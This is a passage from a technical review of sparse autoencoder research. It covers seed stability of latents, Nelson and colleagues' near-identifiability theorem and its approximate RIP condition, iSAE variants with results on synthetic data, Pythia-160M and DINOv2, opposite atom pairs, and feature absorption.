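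The unstable latents in the TopK SAEs mattered less to the reconstruction than the stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. With longer training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

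Individual unstable atoms rarely reappeared in other runs, but each run's unstable atoms spanned much the same space. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable atoms accounted for other runs' unstable atoms nearly as well as for its own. This suggests that different runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, with eight features active at a time. The directions of 80 features were unrestricted, and those of the other 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The codes are not unique when several features from the plane are active. However, about a third of the inputs contained exactly one of the 20, and clustering such inputs recovered some of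 the true directions, so the data held more information about these features than the SAEs used.

Seed stability can also detect a problem that automatic interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, latents could still score well on interpretability, but few were stable across seeds.

### The same dictionary with different codes

These comparisons concern latents' directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also ask whether two runs activate the same latents on the same input. They prove that identical dictionaries don't guarantee this.

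Their proof uses a dictionary with four atoms in one plane. For example, let the atoms be (1, 0), (0, 1) and the unit vectors along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, but it is also the sum of about 0.75 times each of the other two. Both codes have two active atoms and no error, yet they have no atom in common. A TopK SAE's loss is the same for both, so two runs could learn encoders that produce different codes. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whose L1 norm is 1.49 instead of 2.

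The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist but doesn't show that training produces them. With random atoms in 768 dimensions, exact codes with 40 active atoms are unique. But SAEs don't reconstruct their inputs exactly, and if some atoms are close to linearly dependent, several quite different codes may fit an input about equally well.

### Near-identifiability and its assumptions

The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules out near-dependence, but it covers too many sets of atoms to check. Nelson and colleagues propose approximate RIP, which applies the same inequality, with constant δ, only to sets that matter for the data. Each such set S combines the supports of two inputs.

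Their main theorem compares two SAEs trained on the same distribution, without assuming that true features exist. It requires the following:

- Both dictionaries satisfy approximate RIP with δ below 1.
- For every atom, some pair of observed supports has that atom and no other in common.
- On the inputs that share a support, the k strengths vary enough to fill some region of k-dimensional space.
- The inputs have bounded length, and both SAEs reconstruct every input to within a small error ε.

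The two dictionaries and their codes then differ by at most an amount proportional to ε, up to the order and signs of the atoms.

The proof resembles Garfinkle and Hillar's argument about intersecting subspaces. Inputs with the same support lie close to a flat k-dimensional patch. Because both SAEs reconstruct these inputs well and the strengths vary in all k directions, the second SAE must have a patch in nearly the same position. If two supports of the first SAE share only one atom, their patches meet in a line along that atom, and the matching patches of the second SAE must meet in almost the same line. The matching supports therefore also share one atom, which points in nearly the same direction.

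After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues worked on formalizing the proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. To match two patches, the proof needs k sufficiently different inputs that share a support in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed a shared support in only one. The version above corrects this. They also found that two other assumptions were unnecessary.

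The theorem requires ε to be very small. For k = 40 and inputs of length 1, it allows an error of at most about 0.0066, even if δ is 0 and the strengths vary as favourably as possible. The squared error would have to be below 0.00005 on every input. A TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.166, so its typical error was about 60 times the limit. The theorem shows what could make SAEs agree, but its guarantee does not apply to this one.

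### Measuring how close the atoms are to dependence

To measure approximate RIP, Nelson and colleagues take the 2k latents with the largest encoder scores on an input, ignoring signs. They use this set as a stand-in for the combined supports of two inputs that are likely to interfere. They then compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of the matrix of dot products between these atoms and average their squared distances from 1, the value for perpendicular atoms:

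R(S) = average over i of (λᵢ − 1)².

This equals the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in the set, averaged over the atoms. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/n, so the expected value for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions is 79/768, or about 0.10.

The TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M scored 0.183, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.048 between atoms in the set, compared with 0.036 for random atoms. Latents with high scores on the same input therefore have atoms somewhat more similar than random ones. Penalizing R(S) during training lowered the score to 0.114, close to the random value.

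A low R(S) doesn't rule out a serious problem, because R(S) is an average and the theorem depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1. Random atoms have a score of 0.10, so a typical eigenvalue is about 0.32 away from 1, but the most extreme one in a set of 80 is about 0.75 away. If 79 atoms are mutually perpendicular and the 80th duplicates one of them, the eigenvalues are 0, 2 and 78 ones, and the score is only 0.025. Yet no code that uses the duplicated atom is unique, and approximate RIP fails for every δ below 1.

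### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE:

1. The AbsTopK activation keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value, so a latent can be negative.
2. A penalty on R(S) discourages similar atoms among latents that score highly together.
3. A multi-step encoder repeats z ← AbsTopK(Mz + W(x − b)) five times, where M is a learned matrix. This lets active latents suppress others, as in learned ISTA.

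The "identifiable SAE", or iSAE, uses the first two changes, and iSAE-ME uses all three. Nelson and colleagues trained each version with several seeds and measured the average absolute cosine between paired atoms and the overlap between codes. The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. If each run has 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.4 means that about 23 are active in both. They also replaced each encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit to see how consistent the codes could be with a better solver.

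The synthetic data had 4,096 planted features in 768 dimensions with 40 active, like the small SAE in earlier sections. The feature directions were random in one version and clustered in the other.

| Planted directions | SAE | Squared error | R(S) | Code overlap | Overlap with solver | Atom similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| Random | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
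| Random | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Random | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
| Clustered | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| Clustered | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| Clustered | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |

The large gap between TopK and AbsTopK comes at least partly from how Nelson and colleagues generated the data. They drew feature strengths from a normal distribution, so about half of the active ones are negative. A TopK SAE can't output negative values, so it would need 8,192 atoms, twice as many as it has, to cover both signs of every feature. The comparison shows that AbsTopK suits signed features, but it doesn't show that a language model's features are signed.

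With random directions, two AbsTopK runs learned very similar dictionaries but shared only about 26 of the 40 active latents. Using the solver with the same dictionaries raised the overlap to about 38, so most of the disagreement came from AbsTopK's one-step encoder. The multi-step encoder in iSAE-ME removed nearly all of the disagreement.

The penalty had little effect for random directions, which were already well separated. For clustered directions, it lowered R(S) from 0.229 to 0.095 and made runs agree more. But iSAE-ME, which trains with the same penalty, had a much lower error and an R(S) of 0.230. The true dictionary probably has a similar R(S). If so, the penalty pushed the simpler iSAE's atoms further apart than the true ones.

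On real activations, the multi-step encoder had the opposite effect. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of the same size on Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2.

| Model | SAE | Squared error | R(S) | Code overlap | Overlap with solver | Atom similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
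| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

In both models, iSAE-ME reconstructed best but agreed least across seeds. It did worse than iSAE on every stability measure, and its code overlap and atom similarity were lower than even the TopK baseline's. In the theorem, a smaller error leads to more agreement, but these errors are too large for it to apply. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training ends at different imperfect solutions. A more flexible encoder may have more ways to reach a low error.

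The penalty made the solver's codes more consistent in both models, as expected from a dictionary with less similar atoms. It made the SAE's codes more consistent on DINOv2 but less consistent on Pythia-160M, where AbsTopK without the penalty had the highest overlap.

The SAEs with more consistent codes were also not clearly more useful. All four versions for Pythia-160M were 91% accurate at predicting labelled concepts from a few latents. In a test that removes an unwanted concept from a classifier by switching off latents, the TopK baseline scored best. Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favour TopK, because zero clearly means "absent" when a latent can't be negative.

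### Atoms in opposite directions

AbsTopK addresses a pattern found in trained dictionaries, where two atoms point in almost exactly opposite directions. Dorrell describes a study by Sun and colleagues (2025) of dense latents, which fire on 10–50% of tokens, in SAEs for Gemma 2. These latents formed opposite pairs in SAEs with non-negative codes, but the pairs disappeared with AbsTopK. The obvious explanation is that the model stores a quantity that varies in both directions, and a non-negative code needs one latent for each direction.

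Dorrell found the exact solution for the simplest case, in which all the data lie along one line and the SAE minimises an L1 loss. The best solution never needs more than two latents, even if the data include an outlying cluster of large values. When λ is small, the decoder's constant vector is the median of the data, because the median minimises the average distance to all the points and the L1 penalty is proportional to that distance. There is then one latent for each side of the median that contains data.

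Suppose a quantity is 0 on 60% of tokens, 1 on 20% and 2 on 20%. The median is 0 and all other values are above it, so one latent is enough. If the quantity is 0 on 40% of tokens, 1 on 20% and 2 on 40%, the median is 1. The best SAE then uses two opposite latents, one for values above 1 and one for values below it. Their average L1 norm is 0.8, compared with 1.0 for a single latent that starts from 0.

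The SAE switches from one latent to two when the quantity is above its minimum on half of the tokens. Each latent then covers one side of the median, so neither can fire on more than half of the tokens, which matches the upper limit that Sun and colleagues observed. The SAE splits the quantity in the second example even though that quantity is never negative. An opposite pair therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a quantity with two signs, because it can also result from a common one-sided feature and the SAE's choice of constant vector.

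Nelson and colleagues treat opposite pairs of atoms as an obstacle to identifiability, because two opposite atoms have an absolute cosine of 1. This is a serious problem for signed codes, since either atom can replace the other. Non-negative codes don't allow that substitution, and an L1 penalty discourages activating both atoms at once, because their contributions would only cancel out. Approximate RIP still fails if one input activates the first atom and another input activates the second, because their combined supports contain two linearly dependent atoms. The theorem therefore excludes some dictionaries whose non-negative codes may be well determined.

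Signed codes can represent each pair with one latent, which frees latents for other features. If most features came in pairs, AbsTopK should have reconstructed real activations better than TopK at the same size, but Nelson and colleagues found it slightly worse on both models. They note that this differs from the results of Zhu and colleagues (2025), who introduced AbsTopK, and suggest that the training procedures may explain the difference.

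Signed latents can also merge two features when the features themselves are one-sided. If a network stores two unrelated features in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy models did, an AbsTopK SAE can represent both with a single latent, positive for one and negative for the other. Every run could learn that latent, and the usual comparisons, which ignore signs, would count that as perfect agreement.

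### Agreement on the wrong dictionary

Planted features let researchers compare how closely runs match each other with how closely they match the true features. In the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, the atoms of standard TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with atoms from other runs but only 0.48 with the true features. If the runs' errors were independent, two runs should match each other less closely than either matches the true features. The closer match between runs suggests that they share some errors.

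The SAE with ranked latents showed the opposite pattern, with an average cosine of 0.81 to the true atoms and 0.66 between runs. Independent errors would produce about this much agreement, since two directions that deviate independently from the truth have a cosine of roughly 0.81², or 0.66. The ranked SAE would seem only slightly better than the standard one if judged by agreement between runs alone, although it recovered the true features far more accurately.

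Training pushes every run toward the mistake of absorption, because the composite labrador atom gives a lower loss than the true one. Runs that reach the minimum all learn the composite atom, and their atoms and codes match perfectly.

Nelson and colleagues' theorem cannot rule this out, because its assumptions concern the SAE's own latents. With the true atoms, every support that contains "labrador" also contains "dog", so no two supports have only "labrador" in common, and the true dictionary fails the theorem's condition on supports. After absorption, the "dog" latent and the composite latent never fire together. If the other active latents vary enough, some pair of supports then has only the composite latent in common, so the absorbed dictionary can meet the condition.
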